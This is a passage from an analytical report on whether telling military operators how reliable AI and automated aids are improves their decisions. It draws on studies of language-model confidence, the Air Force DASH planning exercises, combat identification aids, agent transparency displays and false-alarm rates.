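A model's written explanation may omit a useful warning that its internal probabilities contain. Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of this information is lost, using 301 people recruited online. Participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right, without seeing the model's own confidence.

The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. The participants' estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

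Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors. This is a problem for staff work because length used to be some evidence that somebody had done the work, and a model can now produce a long, well-organised annex about anything in seconds.

The researchers then had the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and kept only the responses in which this wording matched the model's internal confidence. For these responses, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Because the researchers selected the responses from existing data, no group of participants used a model that always matched its wording to its confidence.

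However, the participants' own answers did not become more accurate. Most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to do better than the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Trained staff officers, who can also look things up or send out a patrol, might do better on their own subject, and the models in the study are old. Still, the result separates two of the links in the chain described at the start, because the participants understood the warning but could not use it to give better answers.

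### The DASH exercises: fast plans, and how many would work

The US Air Force has compared human and machine planning in a series of exercises called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Each gave software teams about two weeks with military operators. The table combines figures from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* and an official article by Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

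| Exercise (2025) | Machine speed | Human speed | Plans that would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April | About 7 times faster than humans | – | Machines made no more mistakes than humans |
| DASH-2, July | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | "On par" with humans; one tool at 70% |
| DASH-3, September | Under a minute | About 19 minutes | Best tool 97%; humans 48% |

The DASH-3 result is less decisive than it looks, because the 97% belongs to the best tool and Henley gives no figure for the others. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave several other reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately put the human planners under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One planner was an airman with two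 years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides got about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the text into a form its software could use. Data from an enemy won't arrive in that condition. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

DASH-3 also can't show whether the developers had fixed the known fault from DASH-2, where software overlooked the weather, because the DASH-3 simulation did not fully include weather. People introduced weather effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

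The methods for estimating a language model's confidence may not apply to the software used in DASH. The Air Force did not name the companies, and its articles describe the software only as "AI" and "algorithms". Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations in DASH-3 but remained wary of them, particularly with language models that lack military jargon. His comment suggests that some of the tools used language models, but it is unclear which ones or for what. The War Zone used the word "hallucinations" in its headline about DASH-2, but the fault described in the article was that a planner left out a relevant factor, which can also happen with conventional planning software. The DASH figures are therefore evidence about machine planning in general, and offer little evidence about whether a language model can recognise its own bad plans.

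The faster a model produces plans, the more important it is that it can tell staff what it does not know. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be invalid, and an officer would need 100 hours to check all 6,000 at one minute each. If 97% were valid, only 180 would be bad, but the officer would see about 32 good plans for every bad one and might well stop checking. According to Breaking Defense, a general described DASH-2's errors as subtle, so a quick look wouldn't catch many.

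Unlike remembered facts, plans can be tested by a separate program. Conventional software can check whether a weapon's sensor suits the forecast weather, or whether an aircraft has enough fuel for its route. But like the simulators that forecast a vehicle's mission, such a program catches only the faults that somebody thought to include. Another option is to keep the task small. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-network programmes, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in narrow uses people still have a good idea of what the answer should look like, so they can second-guess the software.

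### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, the reliability of AI became an issue in a public contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on fully autonomous weapons, meaning those with no human in the loop. It kept the first mainly to protect democratic values and the second largely because of doubts about the technology's competence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

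He did not oppose such weapons in principle, and said they might be critical to national defence. He also supported partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

Amodei said the Pentagon would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use" of their models. He said it had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, label the company a supply-chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to force it to accept those terms. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) describes the demand as "unrestricted use", which is broader because "any lawful use" would leave legal limits in place. Neither description comes from the Pentagon.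 The government later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and according to Gupta, Pentagon users resisted the phase-out because they expected recertification to take 12 to 18 months.

The Pentagon could demand any lawful use of the models while agreeing that they aren't ready, because the demand is about who decides how they are used. Amodei's claim about reliability is a separate, technical one, and his statement includes no test results to support it. The claim is still plausible, because a fully autonomous weapon would have to rely on its model to abstain when unsure, and published tests show that abstention ranges from almost perfect in some models to almost absent in others. Those tests covered trivia and microbes, though, and a weapon would need tests on targets and decoys.

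Amodei would not accept weapons with no human involved, but Anthropic continued to support Claude's use in operational planning. That makes the staff officer the safeguard against the model's errors. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that this safeguard is weak if the officer sees only the model's prose, at least when the officer doesn't already know the subject.

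## Does telling operators how reliable a system is improve their decisions?

A staff officer reading a language model's plan usually gets no estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. For more than twenty years, researchers have tested whether giving people this kind of information helps, on tasks such as spotting camouflaged soldiers and flying iced-up aircraft. It usually changes how much people rely on a machine. It improves their decisions less often, because someone who has learned to doubt the machine still needs to find a better answer.

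### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and decided whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. A decision aid also indicated whether a soldier was present.

The students at first assumed that the aid was trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. Such distrust is likely to lead to underreliance. A student who is right on 70% of slides should usually follow an aid that is right on 90%, but seeing it make ten mistakes in a hundred can be enough to make people distrust it.

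Telling the students why the aid might err reversed this effect. It raised their trust and made them rely on the aid more, even when that reliance wasn't warranted. Perhaps people suspect the whole machine when they can't explain an error, but treat the error as an exception when they know its cause. People also can't learn from a general explanation how often the aid fails or whether it is failing now. A drone crew told that "snow confuses this software" may therefore be reassured, unless they are also told that accuracy in snow is 30%.

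### A rifle aid that recognises only friends

*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001) describes identification aids designed to help individual soldiers avoid friendly fire. The soldier sends a microwave or laser signal towards a possible target, and a returned signal identifies the target as a friend. If no signal returns, the aid can only report "unknown", because the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with broken equipment, as the Tornado was in 2003.

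A "friend" reply is therefore much more reliable than an "unknown" one. Suppose a soldier meets 50 enemies and 50 friends, and half of the friends have faulty equipment. The aid reports "unknown" for all 50 enemies and 25 of the friends, so 67% of its "unknown" replies refer to enemies. If only a quarter of the friends have faulty equipment, the figure is 80%, but the soldier can't work out either percentage from the word "unknown".

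In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested "unknown" replies with those two levels of reliability. Twenty-four participants fought simulated engagements with and without the aid, and the researchers told half of them how reliable the aid was.

To measure reliance, they used a distinction from signal detection theory. **Sensitivity** (*d′*) is how well a person can tell enemies from friends. **Response bias** (*c*) is how ready the person is to shoot when unsure. If *H* is the share of enemies the person shoots and *F* is the share of friends, then

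d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who shoots 84% of enemies and 16% of friends has a *d′* of 2 and a *c* of 0. Someone who shoots 93% of enemies and 31% of friends also has a *d′* of 2, but a *c* of −0.5. The two people can tell the sides apart equally well, but the one with the lower *c* is more ready to fire.

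A person who relies on the aid appropriately should be readier to fire on an "unknown" when 80% of unknowns are enemies than when 67% are. Participants who were told the aid's reliability adjusted their response bias to it more closely than those who had to judge it from experience. This is good evidence that disclosure improves reliance, but weaker evidence about friendly fire, because a person's bias can shift in the right direction without the person getting better at telling friends from enemies.

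Participants' trust in the aid was correlated with their beliefs about its reliability and with their reliance on it, but those beliefs were not directly correlated with reliance. This fits Lee and See's account, in which beliefs affect reliance through trust, although a sample of 24 can't establish it.

The same reliability figure can have different effects depending on how it is displayed. *Beyond Identity* (Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, 2011) compared a pie chart with a random mesh, a patch of mixed colours whose proportions show the reliability. It also compared showing reliability together with the target's identity and showing the two separately. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the two were combined. Those who saw the mesh told targets apart better than those who saw the pie chart, although in a second experiment, which used still scenes, this advantage appeared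 only when reliability was low.

Soldiers also use such information, but less than they should. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, gave 28 soldiers a system that highlighted possible targets in a virtual environment. In some conditions it highlighted enemies more often than friends, so a highlight was a clue to identity. The system helped the soldiers find targets, especially at night. They were more willing to call a highlighted figure an enemy when the highlight made that more likely, but their willingness shifted less than the odds justified.

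### Labels on a gunner's screen

A recent Australian experiment studied a kind of software closer to what armies now use. In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 81 officer trainees for *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. Each trainee played a gunner with a remotely controlled weapon, covering colleagues 500 metres away, and watched 12 video clips. In each clip, a person appeared and produced a weapon, a camera or a phone. The screen showed a correct AI label, a wrong one or none, and the trainees knew that labels could be wrong.

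The labels made no significant difference in either group of trainees. With clear footage, the first group decided correctly 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with none and 75.9% with wrong ones. The researchers suspected that the clips were too easy, so they blurred the footage for a second group of 27. That group decided correctly 69.4% of the time with correct labels, 66.7% with none and 72.2% with wrong ones.

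Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the trainees trusted their own eyes, and that both the fears and the hopes about such labels may be premature. However, half of the labels in the study were wrong by design, so trainees who ignored them were right to do so. Trainees might respond differently to a product that is right 95% of the time.

The blurred round was also too small to rule out important effects. For one type of scene, the statistical model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label, but the difference was not statistically significant.

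The trainees most needed help identifying the camera, which had an unusual shape. In clear footage, their estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% when a uniformed figure held a rifle and 32% when he held the camera, which means they usually shot the person with the camera. But the published analysis averages the effect of labels over the rifle and camera clips, so it can't show whether correct labels reduced shootings of people holding cameras.

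### One overall figure or a running update

A single reliability figure doesn't help an operator decide in which cases to follow an aid. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time in familiar conditions and 45% of the time in unfamiliar ones, and is used in each half the time. Its overall reliability is 70%. An operator who knows only that figure can always follow the aid, never follow it, or ignore it at random, and none of these is a good policy.

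McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested the alternative with 30 instructor pilots. Each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid that helped to detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Pilots need to know where the ice is because ice on the wings and ice on the tail call for opposite responses. Lowering the nose helps a pilot recover from a wing stall but makes a tail stall worse.

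The researchers told 15 of the pilots only how reliable the aid was overall. The other 15 also saw the aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy better.

This is the strongest result for telling operators about a system's confidence, because the participants were professionals and the measure was whether the aircraft stalled. The displayed confidence was also informative. Running updates from the Air Force's overconfident target recogniser would have been worse than a single accurate figure for its overall reliability.

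The pilots could also use the warning, since they could feel the aircraft respond and knew how to fly both recoveries. Compared with having no aid, 27 pilots in an earlier simulator experiment handled icing better with an accurate aid and worse with an inaccurate one. The harm was greatest when the aid issued commands instead of describing the aircraft's condition, and when the type of icing was unfamiliar, because pilots who didn't recognise the icing had little basis for spotting the aid's mistake.

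Running updates on an aid's reliability matter most when its performance varies. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that an operator who starts with the right level of trust must also readjust it when the system's performance fluctuates or another source contradicts the system.

### Confidence scores that change reliance but not accuracy

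Other experiments have found that people use confidence information sensibly and still do no better overall. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people recruited online to guess from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made an initial guess and then gave a final answer. In between, some saw the AI's prediction, and some saw its confidence.

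Participants who saw the confidence score appropriately deferred to the AI more when its confidence was high than when it was low. But their final answers were not significantly more accurate. The participants and the AI had much the same facts about each person, such as age, education and occupation, and tended to find the same people hard to judge, so when a low score led participants to rely on themselves, their own guesses were poor too. In a smaller follow-up, showing participants which facts had driven each prediction did not lead them to defer more when the AI's confidence was higher.

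*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found the same pattern in a task designed with advice from Australian defence. Participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission with the help of a recommender that was right 75% of the time. Half of them also saw whether the recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When it was only somewhat confident, these participants rejected more of its bad advice but also more of its good advice. In the terms used for the rifle aid, this was a change in response bias but not in sensitivity, and overall they were no more accurate than participants who saw no confidence information.

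Participants did choose more accurately when they were shown how the recommender had reached its advice, including which environmental factors it had taken into account. If the software had left out the effect of wind, for instance, they could see the omission and correct it, whereas a rating of "somewhat confident" would indicate only that there may be a mistake somewhere.

People may still accept bad advice after being told that a system is imperfect. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) compared recommenders that were right 65% and 90% of the time. The researchers told one group that its recommender was "only reasonably reliable" and the other that its recommender was "highly reliable" but "not perfect". Showing more of the reasoning stopped people from rejecting good advice from the weaker recommender. It didn't stop them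 from accepting bad advice from the stronger one, probably because few people keep checking a system that is right 90% of the time. This is a problem for armies, which will want to field the more reliable system.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

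On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, the people or the AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23). When people alone were better than the AI, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference to these results.

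Few of the experiments were military, and they varied so much that an average could mask the benefit of displays that worked well. Comparing the human-AI team with its better member may also be the wrong test for a force that won't let software fire by itself. Such a force is choosing between an officer with AI and an officer without it, and in the pooled result, people did better with AI than without it. But the meta-analysis is fairly strong evidence against assuming that a confidence score will improve decisions simply because it is accurate.

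### What the operator has to add

The results are consistent when we account for what operators can do after a warning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that matching people's trust more closely to the AI's reliability isn't enough, and that people must also know things that let them compensate for its errors. A warning makes an operator's answers more accurate only if the operator has independent information or skill in the cases where the AI performs poorly.

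Suppose software names the types of vehicle in 100 pictures. It is right on 90% of the 80 clear pictures and 30% of the 20 snowy ones, so an operator who always follows it gets 72 + 6 = 78 right. Now suppose the software flags exactly the snowy pictures, and the operator judges those alone. If *f* is the share of pictures flagged, *h* is the operator's accuracy on them and *m* is the machine's, then

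change in accuracy = f × (h − m)

| What the operator has for the snowy pictures | Operator's accuracy on them | Total right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The same pictures and little training | 20% | 76 |
| The same pictures and the same skill as the software | 30% | 78 |
| Long experience of winter camouflage | 60% | 84 |
| A radar pass or a patrol's report | 90% | 90 |

In every row, the warning is perfect and the operator always follows it. The rows differ only in the operator's alternative, which determines whether the warning adds 12 correct answers or removes two.

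The second row of the table roughly describes the census participants and most of the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study, who recognised a language model's doubtful answers but couldn't correct them. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots belong further down the table, as do Conlon and colleagues' participants, who could take over and drive the robot when it reported low confidence.

Even a warning that identifies exactly which answers are wrong leaves the operator to find the right ones. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (2021) describes an experiment in which an assistant pointed to an objective's location and was right 70% of the time. It was wrong whenever its data were more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor. In some conditions, participants could see the data's age and the number of sensors. Anyone who worked out the rule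 could identify every wrong answer in advance, but would then have to find the objective without the assistant.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) found that participants sorting shapes sought an aid's help more often on difficult tasks and were more influenced by it. In the first experiment, participants worked with one kind of aid at a time, and the aid made them more efficient, especially when the task was hard. In the second, reliable help, unreliable help and no help came in random order, and the benefit was less clear. Combat is more like the second experiment, because a recogniser's reliability can change from one hillside to the next. If fog obscures the view of both the camera and the soldier, the soldier will rely more on the camera when it is least reliable.

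Operators also have to know when their own judgment is better than the system's. The Australian trainees were overwhelmingly confident in their decisions, even the wrong ones, and were more confident with the blurred footage than with the clear footage. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li et al., 2025) found that people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's stated confidence and could stay there after the AI was gone. Telling participants straight away whether each decision was correct reduced the effect. A drone crew rarely gets such feedback, so its members might become as certain as the software without becoming any more accurate.

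A warning can help even operators who have no information beyond what the system gives them, if they are allowed to wait. Most of these experiments required an answer every time, but a soldier who gets an "unknown" reply can also hold fire. Suppose that shooting a friend is nine times as bad as letting an enemy go. Firing then makes sense only if the chance that the target is an enemy is above 90%, so a soldier who knows that the chance is 67% or 80% should wait in either case. The soldier is no better at identifying the target, but is less likely to kill a friend. This works only where waiting is reasonably safe, which the Patriot crews had reason to doubt.

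### How far students can stand in for soldiers

Many of the participants in this research are students. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), for example, 70 people from the Dalhousie University community in Canada, with an average age of 20, searched sonar images for mines. They all received course credit and ten Canadian dollars, although the researchers had told them that only the top quarter would get the money. *Leading the Convoy* gave students and special operations members the same problem, in which a human and an automated adviser disagree. The students' average age was 19, and the special operations members' was 38.

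Students are reasonable substitutes for soldiers in studies of basic habits of perception and judgment. Soldiers probably also lose trust after visible errors and accept advice from a system that is nearly always right. The soldiers in Reiner and colleagues' study adjusted too little to a useful clue, much as people do in other laboratory tasks. In a live-fire experiment, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), 12 military police soldiers wore goggles that dimmed their vision and fired rifles fitted with an identification aid that was right either 100% or 60% of the time. Both the dimming and the aid's reliability had significant effects.

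Students are poorer substitutes for soldiers when the result depends on what the operator knows. An experienced reconnaissance soldier may recognise a vehicle from its tracks, or know that no friendly unit is in the valley, so a warning could help that soldier more than it helps a student. A warning may also help soldiers less, because they have rules of engagement, superiors who want results and sometimes, as in the Patriot units, training to trust the system. An experiment in which nobody gives orders includes none of these conditions. The size of an effect in these studies is therefore a poor guide to its size in combat, even where the direction is likely to be the same.

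Laboratory experiments also have a true reliability figure, which armies may not have. In Motherboard's *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot*, Greg Jamieson, who worked on the rifle-aid experiments, said that people wouldn't tell his team how reliable their systems were because the information was sensitive. His group therefore chose the reliability levels itself and measured how good an aid would have to be to help soldiers. In the field, somebody would have to measure the system's reliability where the soldiers were fighting and be willing to give them the figure.

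## What should the operator's display show, and when should it interrupt?

A force that has measured a system's reliability and is willing to share the figure still has to fit it onto a screen that may already hold a map, a video feed and messages from headquarters. In experiments, telling operators the reasons for a machine's advice has helped fairly often, but adding further detail has sometimes cancelled the benefit. When failures are rare, warnings that interrupt the operator will usually be false alarms, even if the warning system is good.

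### Three levels of information

The best-known military model of what to display is Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT), which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. In this research, an agent is software or a robot that pursues a goal with some independence, and it is transparent if the operator can see what it is doing and why. The model borrows from the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives their surroundings, understands them and projects what will happen next. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of the model's early experiments, sets out three matching levels of information. The table gives an invented message at each level for the desert-trained drone over the snowy forest.

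| Level | What the operator learns | Sample message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing | "Searching northern forest for armoured vehicles. 60% covered. None detected." |
| 2 | Why | "Flying low because trees block the view from the planned height. Identifying vehicles with software trained on desert images." |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | "Search ends in 12 minutes. In snow, about 3 in 10 identifications are likely to be right. Vehicles under branches may not be detected." |

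An operator who sees only the first message could easily conclude that the forest is empty. The third message prevents this, but the drone can display "3 in 10" only if somebody has tested the software over snow. If nobody has, it should display "accuracy over snow unknown".

Level 2 is useful mainly because the operator may have information the machine lacks. Suppose the drone's planner avoids a valley because of an old report of a missile launcher there. If the display shows that reason, an operator who has read this morning's intelligence can tell the planner to ignore the report. If it shows only the route, the operator may never realise the detour is unnecessary.

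Designers don't have to show all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and the expected result. This is plausible, but nobody had tested it when *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed the research for Australia's defence science agency.

### What the experiments found

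In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues asked college students to defend a base with uncrewed air, ground and sea vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and a backup. Its first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions, because it lacked information such as the commander's intent or recent intelligence. Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third added uncertainties, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

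Kimberly Stowers and colleagues ran a follow-up with a similar task and a modified screen that showed uncertainty separately from the rest of the forecast.

The Autonomous Squad Member experiments used a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for a squad on foot. Participants watched the surroundings for threats while monitoring the robot on a small display. Icons showed the robot's goal, its main reason for acting and the expected effect on its time and resources. The most detailed version of the display also showed uncertainty, for example with a haze around an icon whose position was in doubt.

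A fourth set of experiments used RoboLeader, an agent that recommended route changes for a convoy. One group of participants saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason, such as "Dense Fog", and a third saw the recommendation, the reason and the age of the report behind it.

The table draws on the 2018 review and Bhaskara. The first figure in each of Mercado and colleagues' series is calculated from the increases Bhaskara reports.

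| Experiment | Accuracy | Trust | Response time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Good plans accepted: 76%, 87%, 89%. Bad plans rejected: 55%, 67%, 81% | Rose | No change | No change |
| Stowers and colleagues | Best with uncertainty shown | Rose for the agent's analysis | Longer | No rise |
| Autonomous Squad Member | Forecasts improved understanding; uncertainty added nothing | Highest with forecasts; uncertainty added nothing | Not measured | No change |
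| RoboLeader, first experiment | Fewer bad plans accepted with a reason; gain lost when the report's age was added | Lowest with the reason alone | No change | Measures disagreed |

In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, showing the agent's reasons helped participants accept good plans and reject bad ones. Showing its uncertainty barely changed how often they accepted good plans, but it raised the rate at which they rejected bad ones by 14 percentage points. Participants chose correctly in about 68% of missions with the basic display and 86% with the fullest one. Always following the agent would have been correct in 62.5%.

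That result is more encouraging than those of the confidence-score experiments described earlier, probably because participants had received intelligence messages containing what the agent had missed. A hint of doubt prompted them to recheck those messages, which could settle the question.

The follow-up gives weaker support to uncertainty displays. Bhaskara notes that an early report of it omitted the statistics needed to tell whether adding uncertainty improved decisions beyond the gain from the forecast. Participants also rated the display with uncertainty as the least usable. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, warn that showing uncertainty may reduce both usability and trust. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), which compares basic information, reasoning and uncertainties, reports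 that the fuller displays improved decisions and made trust more appropriate, but that participants took longer to respond, presumably because they had more to read. A planner usually has time for that, but the Patriot crew that had a minute to decide about the Tornado might not have.

In the Autonomous Squad Member experiment, displaying uncertainty added nothing, perhaps because participants only had to monitor the robot and had no decision for which uncertainty mattered. Even the forecasts had modest benefits, since differences between the displays accounted for less than 10% of the variation in trust and in understanding. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, likewise found that adding uncertainty to the interface did not increase trust further.

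RoboLeader provides the clearest case of extra detail doing harm. When the message gave a reason such as "Dense Fog", participants accepted fewer bad recommendations. When it also gave the report's age as one hour, they accepted about as many as participants who saw no reason. The researchers suspect the figure was ambiguous. An hour-old report of fog could be recent enough to act on or too old to matter, and the display didn't indicate which.

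In a second RoboLeader experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. Giving them reasons then had no general benefit, and it seemed to hurt people who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

In the first RoboLeader experiment, participants trusted the agent least with the display that best protected them from its mistakes. A force that chose among the three displays by asking operators which agent they trusted most would have picked the wrong one. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* cites a related result by Hussein and colleagues, who used a simulated swarm of drones. Trust based on the swarm's reliability made participants rely on it more, while trust based on its transparency made them reject more of its wrong answers.

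Showing a robot's reasoning doesn't stop people from losing confidence in it after it makes a mistake, either, according to the U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*. Losing confidence may be appropriate if the reasoning was bad.

The workload results need some caution because most came from questionnaires. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (2016), participants who used the convoy agent reported slightly less workload as they saw more of its reasoning, but physiological measures didn't match their reports. The ambiguous detail in the fullest display seemed to increase their effort.

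A wider review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), covers 17 experiments, about half of them military. The results generally favoured transparency, usually without extra workload, but there were many exceptions. In 12 of the experiments, the participants were students or other non-experts.

In one exception, licensed nuclear operators responded faster and reported less workload when their existing displays showed automatic activity beside the relevant equipment. When the automation ran the whole plant and its activity appeared on separate screens, those screens brought no clear benefit, and operators noticed fewer abnormal readings. The automation differed as well as the display, so the display alone may not explain the difference in results. The comparison still suggests that a drone operator's display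 should show the uncertainty of a detection next to the detection, rather than on a page of system diagnostics.

### Numbers, words, colours and named causes

None of these experiments compared all four ways of expressing uncertainty on the same task, so the evidence for choosing between them is indirect.

A **number** is the most precise format and the only one that testers can check directly against results. It also lets a commander set a threshold. But people easily misread numbers near the extremes. Going from 95% to 99% cuts failures from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100, but it looks like a small improvement. The display also has to make clear what the number measures. "80%" could mean the chance of finishing the search or the chance that a detection is right, so "8 in 10 similar searches finished on time" is clearer. In the experiments with rifle aids, participants used the same reliability figure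 differently depending on how the screen displayed it.

Words are quick to read, but two officers can attach different odds to "fair". Participants who got labels such as "good" and "bad" from Conlon and colleagues' robot mostly acted on them, even when the software had picked the label at random. Because words strongly affect what operators do, designers should tie each label to a published range of probabilities.

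Colours and other visual effects suit maps, where a larger haze around an icon can show that a vehicle may be anywhere within a wider area. The haze brought no benefit in the Autonomous Squad Member experiment. But Mercado and colleagues' display, which combined faded icons with written statements, worked well, so the poor result may have come from the task rather than the graphics.

A **named cause** is the most promising of the four because it suggests what to do next. An operator who sees "sensor degraded by snow" can ask for radar, fly lower or wait for the weather to clear, while one who sees "60%" knows only that something may be wrong. The nuclear operators reported better awareness when messages identified the failed equipment and the cause than when they identified only the equipment, though Van de Merwe and colleagues caution that the questionnaire may partly measure confidence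 in one's own awareness. RoboLeader's "Dense Fog" also reduced complacency, although it explained a recommendation rather than the agent's own uncertainty.

In the follow-up by Stowers and colleagues, the agent also stated an assumption. One message read, "It is uncertain how long the search will take," and added that the agent was assuming a quick find. An operator who knows that the missing man is hiding can see at once that the plan is too optimistic.

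A display that gives only the cause of a problem doesn't show how severe it is, since "degraded by snow" is equally true at 60% accuracy and at 30%. It can also reassure people too much. Dzindolet and colleagues found that students relied more on an aid once they knew why it made mistakes, even when they shouldn't have. Showing the cause, a number and an action together would address both problems, for example, "Vehicle recognition degraded by snow. About 3 in 10 identifications right. Confirm with radar." This combination is a reasonable inference from separate results, but it still needs to be tested as a whole.

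Operators should still see how old a report is, despite the problems with showing this in RoboLeader, because stale intelligence was probably behind the strike on the school in Minab. A designer could state what the age implies, as in "Building use last confirmed eight years ago. Check before approving."

### Why most warnings about rare failures are false

Messages like these can stay on the screen until the operator looks at them. A warning that interrupts takes the operator away from other work, which is hard to justify when failures are rare, as they were for the drone looking for tanks.

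Suppose a vehicle fails at 1 task in 100. Its warning catches 90% of the failures and also sounds on 5% of the tasks that would have succeeded. In 10,000 tasks there are 100 failures, of which 90 trigger the warning. There are also 9,900 successes, of which 495 trigger it. The chance that a warning is true is

P(failure | warning) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 90 / 585 ≈ 15%

This warning will therefore give the operator 11 false alarms for every two true ones. It is still informative, because the chance of failure is 15% when it sounds and about 0.1% when it doesn't, compared with 1% overall. But after a morning of false alarms, the operator remembers only that it keeps sounding for no reason.

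Making the detector more sensitive hardly helps. Even if it caught every failure, only 17% of its warnings would be true. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% of successes would instead raise that share to 48%.

That impression can cancel out the benefit of a good detector. If the operator in the example gets fed up and checks only one warning in five, the detector catches 90% of failures but the operator acts on only 18% of them. A cruder detector that caught 60% of failures and almost never gave a false alarm would protect the vehicle better if the operator checked every warning.

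The 15% figure also depends on where the vehicle is. If conditions become so bad that 70 tasks in 100 fail, and the detector's error rates stay the same, about 98% of warnings will be true, but about one in five tasks without a warning will fail. An operator who has learned in easy conditions to ignore warnings and rely on their absence would then be wrong to do either.

### How graded alarms help

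A graded alarm uses several levels instead of one. The table uses an invented split of the 585 warnings in the example, with red for those where the detector has strong evidence and amber for the rest.

| Display | Tasks that fail | Tasks that succeed | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60 | 50 | 55% |
| Amber | 30 | 445 | 6% |
| No warning | 10 | 9,405 | 0.1% |

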